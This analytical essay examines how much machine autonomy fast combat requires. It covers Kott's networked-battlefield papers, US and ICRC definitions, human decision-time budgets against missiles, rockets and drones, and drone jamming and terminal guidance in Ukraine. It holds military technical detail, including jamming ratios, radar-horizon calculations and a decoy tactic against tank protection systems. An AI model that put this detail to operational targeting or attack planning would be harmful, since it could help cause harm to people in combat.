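# Autonomous battlefield devices and the speed of combat: how much machine autonomy fast operations require

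## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Autonomous battlefield devices are networked machines, such as sensors, drones, vehicles, interceptors and munitions, that do part of their work in combat without a person directing them. Armed forces have relied on a few such machines for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Military researchers and planners now argue that armed forces should use many more, because combat is becoming too fast, too crowded and too heavily jammed for people to direct every device.

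For example, a tank may carry an active protection system, which consists of a small radar, a computer and a launcher that fires at incoming projectiles. If a soldier 100 metres away fires a rocket-propelled grenade, it reaches the tank in roughly half a second. In that time the radar has to detect the grenade, the computer has to work out whether it will hit, and the launcher has to fire early enough to stop it. The tank's commander could not press a button in time, so the crew switches the system on before driving into danger and lets it fire automatically.

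### The steps of the argument

Planners generalise from cases like the tank. Laid out as premises, their argument runs like this:

1. Some actions in combat must happen faster than a person can perceive, decide and respond.
2. Radio links between devices and their operators fail, because the enemy jams them, because terrain blocks them or because a force keeps radio silence to avoid detection.
3. Devices outnumber the people available to direct them.
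4. Therefore devices must carry out some actions alone.

Speed, broken links or sheer numbers would each be enough to show that a device must do some things alone. This leaves open what those things are, and they need not include attacking. For example, a drone that loses its radio link can fly home, and a field of sensors can reroute its own messages when the enemy destroys some of the sensors.

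The dispute over autonomous weapons concerns a stronger conclusion: that devices must also choose whom or what to attack. Reaching it takes a further premise:

5. Choosing the target is itself one of the actions that people cannot perform in time, over the link or in sufficient numbers, and nobody could have made the choice beforehand.

That final clause causes most of the difficulty. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. If jamming cuts the operator's video link in that time, the software keeps the target in the camera's view and steers towards it. Engineers call this terminal guidance. The device is then acting alone, but a person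 chose the target shortly before. Ukraine divided the work in much the same way in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while each drone could correct its flight path after losing its pilot's signal.

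The tank's launcher picks its own target, since no person points out the particular grenade. But the crew decided in advance that the system should fire at any projectile about to hit the tank. This is pre-authorisation, which means human approval given beforehand for a class of targets within a stated area, time and set of conditions. It works well here because the class is easy to describe.

The further premise is persuasive when a weapon has to find moving targets that appear only after the communications link is lost. Just Security gives the example of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, which is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target to strike. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Even then, whether autonomy is necessary depends on how much the commander wants the strike. The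 commander could instead send the munition to fixed coordinates, programme it to wait for the signal to return, or forgo the attack. The tank crew has no comparable choice, because the tank will be hit if they do nothing.

A drone's technical ability to find targets also does not determine whether a person or the machine decides to attack. The American company Anduril builds the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated groups. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort.

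### Deadlines and tempo

The tank crew faces an imposed time limit, which is set by the threat. Much of what planners write about the speed of war instead concerns a chosen pace, a speed of operations that a commander selects to gain an advantage and could reduce, though with some drawbacks. They call it tempo, the rate at which a force observes, decides and acts relative to its enemy.

The usual model of tempo is the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in briefings from the 1970s onwards. For example, a fighter pilot observes an enemy aircraft, orients by using training, experience and expectations to interpret the sighting, decides on a manoeuvre, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Boyd also applied it to whole armies.

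Suppose one force completes a cycle in two minutes and its opponent needs six. When the opponent acts, its information is six minutes old. The faster force may have moved three times since then, so the opponent's strike may land where the target used to be. If this happens often enough, the slower side loses control of events.

Because the advantage depends on being faster than the opponent, no fixed speed guarantees it, and it shrinks when the opponent speeds up. Boyd also treated orientation as the central step in the cycle, so a force that automates observing and acting but misreads the situation will make its mistakes sooner.

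### From detection to strike

The "kill chain" describes a single attack, whereas the OODA loop describes a contest between two sides. US forces commonly divide the chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, a sensor finds something warm at the edge of a wood. An analyst or software identifies it as an armoured vehicle and fixes its grid reference. A drone tracks it as it moves. Somebody then decides that it is a lawful target worth attacking and matches a weapon to it. The weapon engages it, and someone assesses the damage from the air. An engagement, meaning one use of force against one target, goes through all six steps.

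Software can take over any of these steps. Automating the targeting step affects who decides on the attack far more than automating the tracking does, and the official definitions are based on that step. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that its users intend to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

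The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC explains that once a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors register something that matches a general profile of a target. The user therefore does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when, or where. By this definition a landmine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, whereas the Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. The two definitions otherwise include mostly the same weapons.

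Neither is universally accepted. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject notes that international forums have no agreed definition, although a UN expert group included a working description close to the American one in its September 2026 report. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that definitions built around the drone or missile leave out the software that combines sensor data and selects the weapon's targets. CSIS would treat that software as a weapon system in its own right.

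The everyday distinction between automation and autonomy can mislead here, because neither official definition depends on how sophisticated the machine is. An automated machine follows a fixed rule, as a mine does when something presses on it, while an autonomous one receives a goal and works out the steps, as a vehicle does when it finds its own way around craters to a bridge. This distinction is blurred, and it does not match the one between weapons that choose targets and weapons that do not. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s. It followed a simple rule, but nobody picked the individual radar, so it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. A drone with far better software falls outside that definition as long as an operator selects every target.

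People who debate these weapons often use terms that describe where the human stands in relation to the decision "loop". These terms correspond only roughly to the Pentagon's categories.

| Position of the human | What the person does | Nearest Pentagon category | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Approves each engagement; the system waits | Semi-autonomous | The Altius, as Anduril's chief executive described its use |
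| On the loop | Supervises; the system acts unless the person stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | A ship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles while a sailor watches |
| Out of the loop | Cannot intervene between activation and engagement | Autonomous, with no supervision | The V2U, as Ukrainian intelligence described it |

These labels describe a moment in an attack better than they describe a machine. The Ukrainian operator is in the loop when selecting a truck. Eighteen seconds before impact, with the link gone, the same operator can no longer call the drone off. Under the Pentagon's definition, the weapon remains semi-autonomous throughout because a person selected the target.

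### Kott's networked battlefield

Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory and several co-authors made the case for a battlefield full of self-directing machines in four papers between 2016 and 2019. *The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016) summarised a planning meeting the laboratory held in November 2015. Its name comes from the "internet of things", the term for connected household and industrial devices. Kott, Swami and West expected that in 20 to 30 years, networked sensors, munitions, vehicles, robots and devices worn by soldiers would dominate warfare, communicating and planning together.

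The best-known number in these papers is a density of up to a million things per square kilometre. It describes a brigade fighting in a megacity and includes civilian devices already there, which the brigade might use. The participants at the meeting offered it as a scale worth exploring. *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, 2018) treats a million as a reasonable expectation, and *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (Kott and Stump, 2019) refers to "millions". The number of connected cameras and thermostats in a city is a good reason to use software to manage networks and filter data, but it has little bearing on whether a machine should decide to fire.

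Kott and colleagues identified human attention as the most severe constraint, ahead of radio bandwidth. Soldiers under stress cannot read the output of such a network, and the meeting's participants guessed that software would have to condense it by a factor of around 10^15 before passing it on. The network would also have to reorganise itself almost entirely without human help, to avoid adding to the soldiers' burden.

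Kott and Alberts (2017) supplied the premise about speed in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, which divides the functions of command between people and machines. They observed that when a plan breaks down, people suffer from information overload, take time to revise their picture of events and sometimes wait for a superior's approval. They argued that machines can and should make such adjustments much faster. But they also warned that people will struggle to understand or trust machines that adapt at an inhuman speed, so automating to relieve a supervisor also makes the supervisor's job harder.

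Kott's 2018 paper gives more space to broken communication links. Jamming or radio silence can make communication intermittent or impossible. A software agent defending a vehicle's computers against malware, for example, usually has to work by itself. Kott still did not want every device to be independent, and judged the AI of the time far short of what the battlefield would demand. Control would range from complete autonomy for an unattended ground sensor to tight human control of certain other systems, changing as needed. In many cases, direct human control would be impossible or limited to deciding whether to take a specific destructive action.

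Kott and Stump described how a commander might direct a group too large for anyone to keep track of its members. Each device decides at random whether to join a task, with a probability that depends on how many devices the task requires. If a commander has 200 drones and a search needs 50, each drone joins with a probability of 50/200, or one in four. About 50 will join, typically give or take six. Nobody assigns particular drones, and the commander doesn't steer them, but still keeps a good deal of control by setting the task and the number of drones needed.

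Kott made an exception for munitions in 2018, writing that weapons intended to impose physical or cyber effects on the enemy "will not be autonomous" and that human soldiers would control them. Kott and Stump repeated the point. The 2016 paper, which lists munitions among the networked things, makes no such exception. The exception did not cover defensive devices such as the tank's active protection system. It also rested on the political assumption that the combatants would comply with a ban on offensive weapons beyond "meaningful human control", the standard under which people must understand, limit and be able to direct each use of force. Kott added that nobody could predict what other countries might decide.

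Countries have not agreed on the ban that Kott expected would leave the choice of offensive targets to people. Mother Jones reported that talks in Geneva in November 2026 among more than 120 states ended without binding rules, and that governments gave themselves two more years to draft proposals. The papers argue for autonomy in sensing, networking, movement and defence, but they do not argue that machines must choose the targets of offensive strikes.

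### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

US military planners have since gone further than Kott in considering full autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures by which US forces determine what to fire at. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it that June in a report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating actions, and envisions systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

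"May require" is a forecast, not an instruction to field anything. The chapter also conflates two quite different futures, one in which AI acts under human monitoring, with a person on the loop, and one in which completely autonomous systems could operate with no one on the loop. Bloomberg's account does not specify which engagements would require monitored AI and which would require full autonomy.

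The doctrine states that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not provide. It also states that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on the history of automated targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use.

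Asked about the document, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the official did not define a critical decision, and "AI technologies" may exclude older rule-based systems such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. US warships have carried the Phalanx for decades, and it can find and fire on incoming missiles by itself.

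The doctrine's reasoning about speed has a weak point. In the doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time from sensor to shooter and to "increase the tempo of operations". But if a force uses AI to raise its own tempo and its people then can't keep up, the force has chosen that pace. It would have to operate that fast only if the enemy's tempo made slower operations untenable, which would need to be shown for particular enemies and kinds of fighting.

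Some official talk about the pace of war has little to do with deadlines or tempo. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots across the US military. In a speech covered in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), he argued that the pace of war was outrunning "the process to support it", a complaint about institutions that adapt too slowly. Vincent obtained an internal memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The memo describes a mission of building cheap uncrewed systems at scale and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying equipment that costs the enemy more than the drones cost to build. Those are reasons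 to buy a lot of drones, but the time anyone has to decide on a strike depends on the threat, the range and the weapon.

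## How much time an engagement leaves for a human decision

A person can approve a shot at an incoming weapon only if the weapon leaves enough time for it, and a few distances and speeds are enough to estimate that time. The clock starts when a sensor detects the weapon. It stops when the weapon reaches the minimum intercept range, the closest point at which stopping it still does some good. A missile that breaks up just short of a ship, for instance, can still shower the ship with burning debris. So:

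*time available = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ closing speed*

Within that time, sensors have to confirm the detection, the data has to reach somebody, that person has to assess it and approve the shot, and the interceptor has to fly out to meet the threat:

*time needed = sensing + communication + human assessment + approval + interceptor's flight*

Human approval is feasible only if the time available exceeds the time needed. Against a missile closing at 300 metres per second, a crew that wants ten more seconds to decide has to detect the missile 3 km further out.

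*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends, as a rule of thumb, human approval for separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and human supervision where people may decide too slowly.

### How long people take

People respond fastest when they have no judgement to make. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The participants took 0.23 seconds on average, or 0.21 after a correction for equipment delays. Even a trivial choice slows people down. *Rapid vigilance and episodic memory decrements in COVID-19 survivors* gives population averages of 0.3 seconds for clicking on a circle when it appears and 0.5 seconds for clicking left or right depending on which way an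 arrow points.

*Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police training, describes an experiment in which officers already had their guns aimed at a suspect. They still needed 0.38 seconds to return fire after the suspect began to move, while the suspect needed 0.36 seconds to raise a gun and shoot.

Understanding a situation takes longer, usually seconds. A rough civilian comparison is a driver taking back control from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites an analysis of 520 such cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The time varied with the driver's age, the urgency of the situation and whatever else the driver was doing. An officer who must work out whether a radar track is a missile or an airliner probably has a harder task than the driver.

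More time helps only if people use it well. In 1988, the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes had over three minutes to decide whether to fire and still shot down an Iranian airliner, which the crew had mistaken for an attacking aircraft.

### A missile skimming the sea

Some anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the water, so that the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar for most of the flight. The distance to the horizon from a height *h* is √(2*kRh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. The factor *k* is normally 4/3, a correction that, as RF Cafe's *Radar horizon line of sight* explains, allows for the effect of the atmosphere on radar waves. With the numbers filled in, and the missile's own height added, this becomes:

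*radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres*

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away. A taller mast adds only a little range. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* (2026) gives 31.8 km for a radar at 30 metres. Unusual layers of air can lengthen or shorten these distances.

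A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, covers the 28 km in about 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, roughly three times the speed of sound, it takes 28 seconds. QinetiQ's *Aerial targets*, a page from a company that makes practice targets for navies, similarly states that a crew has less than a minute against supersonic sea-skimming missiles.

The crew does not get all of that time. Suppose that the ship wants to hit the missile at least 5 km out and that its interceptor averages 700 metres per second, both assumptions for the sake of the example. Suppose also that its equipment takes 6 seconds from detection to launch. That is the figure for Rapier, a British land-based air defence missile, in SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The budget then looks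 like this:

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the missile to fly from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75 s | 23 s |
| Detection to launch | 6 s | 6 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 7 s | 7 s |
| Left for communication, assessment and approval | 62 s | 10 s |

In a minute, a trained officer can compare the track with known flights and ask a colleague for a second opinion. In ten seconds, the officer can do little more than approve what the display recommends. These times are for one missile and one shot. If six missiles arrive together and one officer must approve each interception in turn, the officer has about ten seconds per missile at the lower speed and under two at the higher.

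The time a crew has to decide depends partly on what its navy bought and deployed beforehand, because a higher radar can detect the missile sooner. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect it from about 235 km, which is 13 minutes away at 300 metres per second and nearly four at 1,000. The radar would have to distinguish a small missile from the reflections off the waves, and the aircraft would have to be on station with a working link to the ship.

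If the missile gets past the outer defences, the crew has only the last 2 km in which to respond, which takes the slower missile less than 7 seconds and the faster one 2. Ships leave this stretch to automatic guns such as the Phalanx. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun also assesses automatically whether it has destroyed its target. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so continuous fire empties the magazine in about 21 seconds.

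The gun uses a simple rule to choose targets. According to SIPRI, its computer fires only at objects that are coming closer, are predicted to hit the ship, and are moving at a speed between two limits, which the crew can adjust. The crew therefore decides when to switch the gun on and which speeds count as a threat, while the computer selects the targets and times the shots.

That rule does not establish what the object is. Guns of this type rarely have equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, but operators of air defence systems generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark zones where it is safe to fire.

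Aegis, the combat system that directs the missiles on many US warships, covers longer distances and has more than one mode. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that Aegis and the Army's Patriot system have automatic modes for large raids that would overwhelm their operators. A person stays on the loop in these modes, and both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. According to SIPRI, crews reserve Aegis's fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The commander chooses the mode according to the threat, so a ship that needs machine speed against a raid can return to human approval afterwards.

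### A rocket fired at a vehicle

TRADOC's *Soviet RPG-7 Antitank Grenade Launcher* (1976), a US Army training bulletin, gives the speeds of the most common weapon of this kind. The grenade leaves the launcher at 117 metres per second. About 11 metres out, a rocket motor ignites and accelerates it to a maximum of 294 metres per second.

A grenade fired from 50 metres away takes at least 0.23 seconds to reach its target, and would take 0.43 seconds if its motor added no speed. Volunteers tested by Woods and colleagues also took an average of 0.23 seconds to press a button when they knew what to expect and had nothing to decide. A vehicle crew would also have to judge the threat.

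A round fired from 300 metres, the distance Soviet doctrine prescribed, takes a little over a second to reach its target. In US tests, a gunner at that distance had less than a 30% chance of hitting an exposed tank with the first round. Gunners therefore have good reason to get closer, which leaves even less time to respond.

Even machines fail at these distances if they react too slowly. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* reproduces estimates by the Congressional Budget Office. A protection system that reacts in 0.3 seconds, about as fast as a person clicking on a circle, can stop an RPG-7 only if the gunner is at least 30 to 100 metres away. That fits the grenade's speed, since it covers 35 to 72 metres in that time, depending on how quickly the motor accelerates it. A system that reacts in half a millisecond can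 stop grenades fired from less than 10 metres away.

SIPRI found 17 models of active protection system that fire interceptors, all designed to go from detection to firing without human approval. The crew can override the system or shut it down, but not in time to prevent a particular shot, so the crew's real decisions come before the engagement. *Trophy active protection system*, a page by the manufacturer Leonardo DRS, states that users of this Israeli-developed system define the zones to protect, while the system engages only threats that endanger the vehicle.

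The crew also has to decide whether to leave the system on near friendly infantry or civilians, because the interceptors and their fragments can injure people outside the vehicle. The Congressional Research Service warned that forces might have to switch the systems off in towns, which are among the most likely places for a close-range ambush.

Remote operation does not change the deadline, but it affects who can switch the system off. According to SIPRI, when Trophy is on an uncrewed vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator. The shutdown is meant to keep the system from running when the operator can't turn it off, even though the operator could never have approved individual shots. A monograph from the US Army War College Press (2026) argues that Pentagon policy should likewise define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement process,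 rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

An enemy can also exploit a fixed rule. The Russian RPG-30 fires a small decoy rocket a fraction of a second before the main one, so that the protection system uses its interceptor on the decoy.

### Rockets and missiles aimed at a wider area

Unlike a system that protects a tank, one that defends a city or a border has to distinguish the rockets worth intercepting from the many that will land in empty fields. Israel's Iron Dome estimates where each rocket will land, and its computer applies priorities that people set in advance to determine whether the rocket is worth intercepting.

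Air defence systems such as Iron Dome and Patriot can run with the operator either in the loop, approving each engagement, or on the loop, supervising and able to override the system. SIPRI reports that the choice depends on the type of threat, how soon it will arrive and the wider situation.

The Phalanx gun shows how surroundings affect what people allow a machine to shoot at. The land-based version is as fast as the naval one, which can also fire on small boats, but US forces use it only against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. SIPRI suggests this is mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher on land.

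### A small drone, a few hundred metres away

Small attack drones are slow compared with missiles, but defenders often notice them late. If a drone approaches at 100 km/h (28 metres per second), and the defenders detect it at 300 metres and must stop it at least 30 metres away, they have just under 10 seconds. If classifying the drone, aiming a gun at it and hitting it take 4 of those seconds, a person has almost 6 seconds to approve the shot.

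Six seconds is enough for an alert soldier who is already watching the screen to decide about one drone. A soldier who is driving or treating a casualty will probably not decide in time. If three drones arrive together, the soldier has 2 seconds for each, unless one approval can cover all three.

The result depends heavily on the assumed detection range of 300 metres. If the defenders detected the drone at 1,500 metres, they would have 53 seconds. Each extra 100 metres gives them 3.6 more seconds against this drone, but only a tenth of a second against the faster anti-ship missile. Better sensors are therefore a far more promising alternative to automatic fire when the target is a drone than when it is a missile.

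Current defences divide the work between operators and machines in different ways. The latest Phalanx can engage drones, and its manufacturer, RTX, says in *Last line of defense* that operators at its control stations can track and identify targets by camera before the gun fires. Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, is more automatic. The War Zone's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones* reports that Rafael has developed a version that is better at stopping attacks from above, including those by drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

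Automatic fire at drones may need more careful limits than automatic fire at rockets. Hardly anything except a weapon flies at a tank at 200 metres per second, but speed does not reliably identify an attack drone, because birds and friendly drones fly about as fast.

Software can also save time without taking over the decision to fire. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trains a program to rank attacking drones in the order defenders should stop them. The ranking shortens assessment, which is usually the longest human step in an engagement. Operators are meant to approve the list or change it.

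### Targets that set no deadline

Some of the strongest critics of autonomous weapons treat automatic defences against incoming projectiles as a lesser concern. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observes that such defences, including the Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, describes most earlier weapons of this kind as defensive, often fixed in place beside their operators and limited to a set type of target.

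The time budget is another reason for the difference. A building or a parked vehicle has a closing speed of zero, so the formula sets no limit on the time available. The same is true of most people, who are not about to attack anyone. The attacker may still be in a hurry, but not because of the target.

Sentry guns use much the same technology as a ship's gun but are designed to detect people. South Korea's Super aEgis II can supposedly detect a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night. Someone running at 5 metres per second would take more than seven minutes to cover 2.2 km. SIPRI reports that the manufacturer originally built the gun to carry out the whole engagement by itself, but prospective customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then added a mode that requires an operator to enter a password and approve the shot. According to the company, every customer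 was using that mode by 2017.

A person with a rocket launcher can leave much less time for a decision than a runner does. Still, these customers had a gun that could fire by itself, and they chose to keep a human decision where they had time for one.

### When the commander chooses the pace

The case for automating attacks on such targets must therefore rest on the advantage of being faster than the enemy. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that the OODA loop can run no faster than the person in its "decide" step, and that an enemy that removes the person will operate at a completely different tempo. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes the same conflict between using AI's speed and keeping human control within the decision cycle, and proposes that commanders delegate authority to machines for local execution.

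The figures in The Cipher Brief come from cyber operations. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to the first observed attack using it fell below a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. If attackers need hours, a defender who takes days to review each repair will lose. The article gives no comparable figures for physical combat and explicitly does not make a blanket case for autonomy.

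Physical weapons also take time to reach their targets, which limits how much a faster decision can speed up an attack. A drone flying 30 km at 100 km/h takes 18 minutes to arrive, so removing a 30-second approval would shorten the attack by less than 3%. If approval takes an hour because the request passes through several headquarters, the commander can save most of that hour by letting a more junior officer approve the attack. A commander with many targets can also add reviewers, since attacks on separate buildings don't have to wait for the same person. Whether the remaining seconds of delay would decide a battle depends on how the enemy responds.

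A rushed display can make a decision seem more urgent than the combat requires. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a hypothetical naval officer whose software identifies, with 94% confidence, a fast attack boat closing on a carrier group. She has time to read the score but not to ask what the other 6% covers, so she approves the strike. A boat travelling at 90 km/h would take ten minutes to cover 15 km, so unless it is about to fire a missile, her deadline comes from the software and the procedures around it.

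The group proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule would exempt interceptions of incoming munitions, where the time available depends on physics rather than doctrine, and commanders could waive it when operations required. The figure comes mostly from studies of drivers. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds.

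Five seconds is a weak guarantee. Drivers need that long to understand a road they can see, while the officer in the example would have to question how the software had matched a radio signal to a boat. The group describes a trained Patriot operator who had less than ten seconds and failed to prevent a friendly aircraft from being shot down. It also concedes that the delay would be a disadvantage against an enemy that engaged at machine speed. The exemption is the more useful part of the proposal because a commander could use it to distinguish an imposed time limit from a chosen pace.

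### Massed drones and mobile launchers

Supporters of greater autonomy can reply that many targets fall between an incoming missile and a parked truck. A large group of attack drones is one example. If 40 drones reach a base within a minute, one person has 1.5 seconds to approve each shot, which is too little for real judgement. But one decision can cover the whole group. Once an officer has checked that no friendly aircraft will be in a particular sector for the next ten minutes, they can authorise fire at every drone that enters it in that time. Tank crews already use this kind of pre-authorisation. It covers the attacking drones, but not the trucks that launched them or the pilots.

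Mobile missile launchers are harder targets because they drive out of hiding, fire and leave. An attacker has only as long as the launcher stays in place, and that time has to include the weapon's flight.

Suppose a launcher stays in place for ten minutes after a drone finds it, and the attacker's missile must fly 100 km at 250 metres per second. The flight takes 6 minutes 40 seconds, which leaves more than three minutes for a person to study the picture and decide. If the launcher stays for only five minutes, the missile arrives too late even if a computer approves the attack instantly. The attacker then needs a weapon that is already nearby, or one that can search for the launcher after it has moved.

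The consequences of missing a launcher also vary. If it is about to fire at a city, waiting may lead to deaths, and the deadline is close to an imposed one, although missile defences may still stop the missile. If it is only driving between hiding places, the attacker loses an opportunity but can keep looking.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed a weapon for this problem, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. According to Work, it was a small munition that could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy any target that matched its library of approved signatures. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link could have solved this by letting an operator decide on each attack, but it would have raised the cost and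 added new vulnerabilities.

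## Why remote control fails: jammed links and too few operators

An operator can decide on each attack remotely only while the data link works and the operator has time to use it. In Ukraine, links often fail and operators often lack time, even when the target itself leaves plenty of time for a decision. Most of the evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. The pilot needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive video. A drone that loses either link usually crashes or misses.

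### How links break

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so that its receiver cannot pick out the pilot's commands. The jammer does not have to be powerful, because it is usually much closer to the drone than the pilot is. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. For two transmitters of equal power with similar antennas:

*noise ÷ commands, as received by the drone = (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²*

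If the pilot is 10 km away and the jammer is 250 metres away, the noise arrives 40², or 1,600, times as strong as the commands. Pilots can switch frequencies, but the enemy can then jam more of them. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, an older drone from the American company Skydio used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming, so the company sent a model that resists it better.

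CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. The pilot of a drone flying at 100 km/h would lose control 7 to 11 seconds before impact. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told CSIS that Ukrainian forces also jam their own drones by accident.

Terrain can break a drone's radio link even when the enemy isn't jamming it. The radar horizon formula also applies to a pilot's antenna. With an antenna 5 metres up and perfectly flat ground, a pilot 20 km away loses radio line of sight to the drone once it descends below about 7 metres, and an attack on a vehicle ends below that height. Hills, trees and buildings cut the signal much earlier in the descent. In a Reuters interview retold in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot with the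 call sign Mex described hitting what looked like a Russian tank at about that distance and said there was "absolutely no way" to have reached it without extra guidance.

Even a working link can be too slow. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. In that time a truck at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 metres, so the pilot is steering toward a place the truck has already left.

### Letting the drone finish the attack

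Terminal guidance removes the need for a link in the last part of the flight. In a demonstration that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law gave to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. The software then tracked the truck in the video and took over the flying. All the computing happens on board, so jamming the radio no longer protects the truck.

The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reported in July that the operator of a newer drone with the company's software can select a target when the drone is up to 1,000 metres away from it. That distance is well outside the range of a portable jammer, and a drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover it. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, gives a shorter distance of 400 to 500 metres for TFL-1, the company's guidance module.

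C.J. Chivers of The New York Times described one such attack in an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In Borysivka in 2025, two Ukrainian soldiers sent a drone called a Bumblebee against a warehouse that Russian troops were using. The drone lost their signal on the way down but kept adjusting its heading and speed, and exploded against an outside wall. Manually piloted drones had missed the same building. Nobody could tell whether the strike had hurt any soldiers, but the Ukrainians expected the Russians to move out.

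The pilot still has to find the target before losing the link. Some systems help a drone cross a jammed area before then by holding its height, speed and direction until the signal returns. Others recognise landmarks. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, a developer says a lost drone can work out its position from features such as crossroads, then either fly home or continue through the jamming. These functions replace the pilot's steering but do not choose what to attack.

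Once the link is lost, though, the operator can't correct the drone's mistakes. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

### Hit rates, prices and numbers in Ukraine

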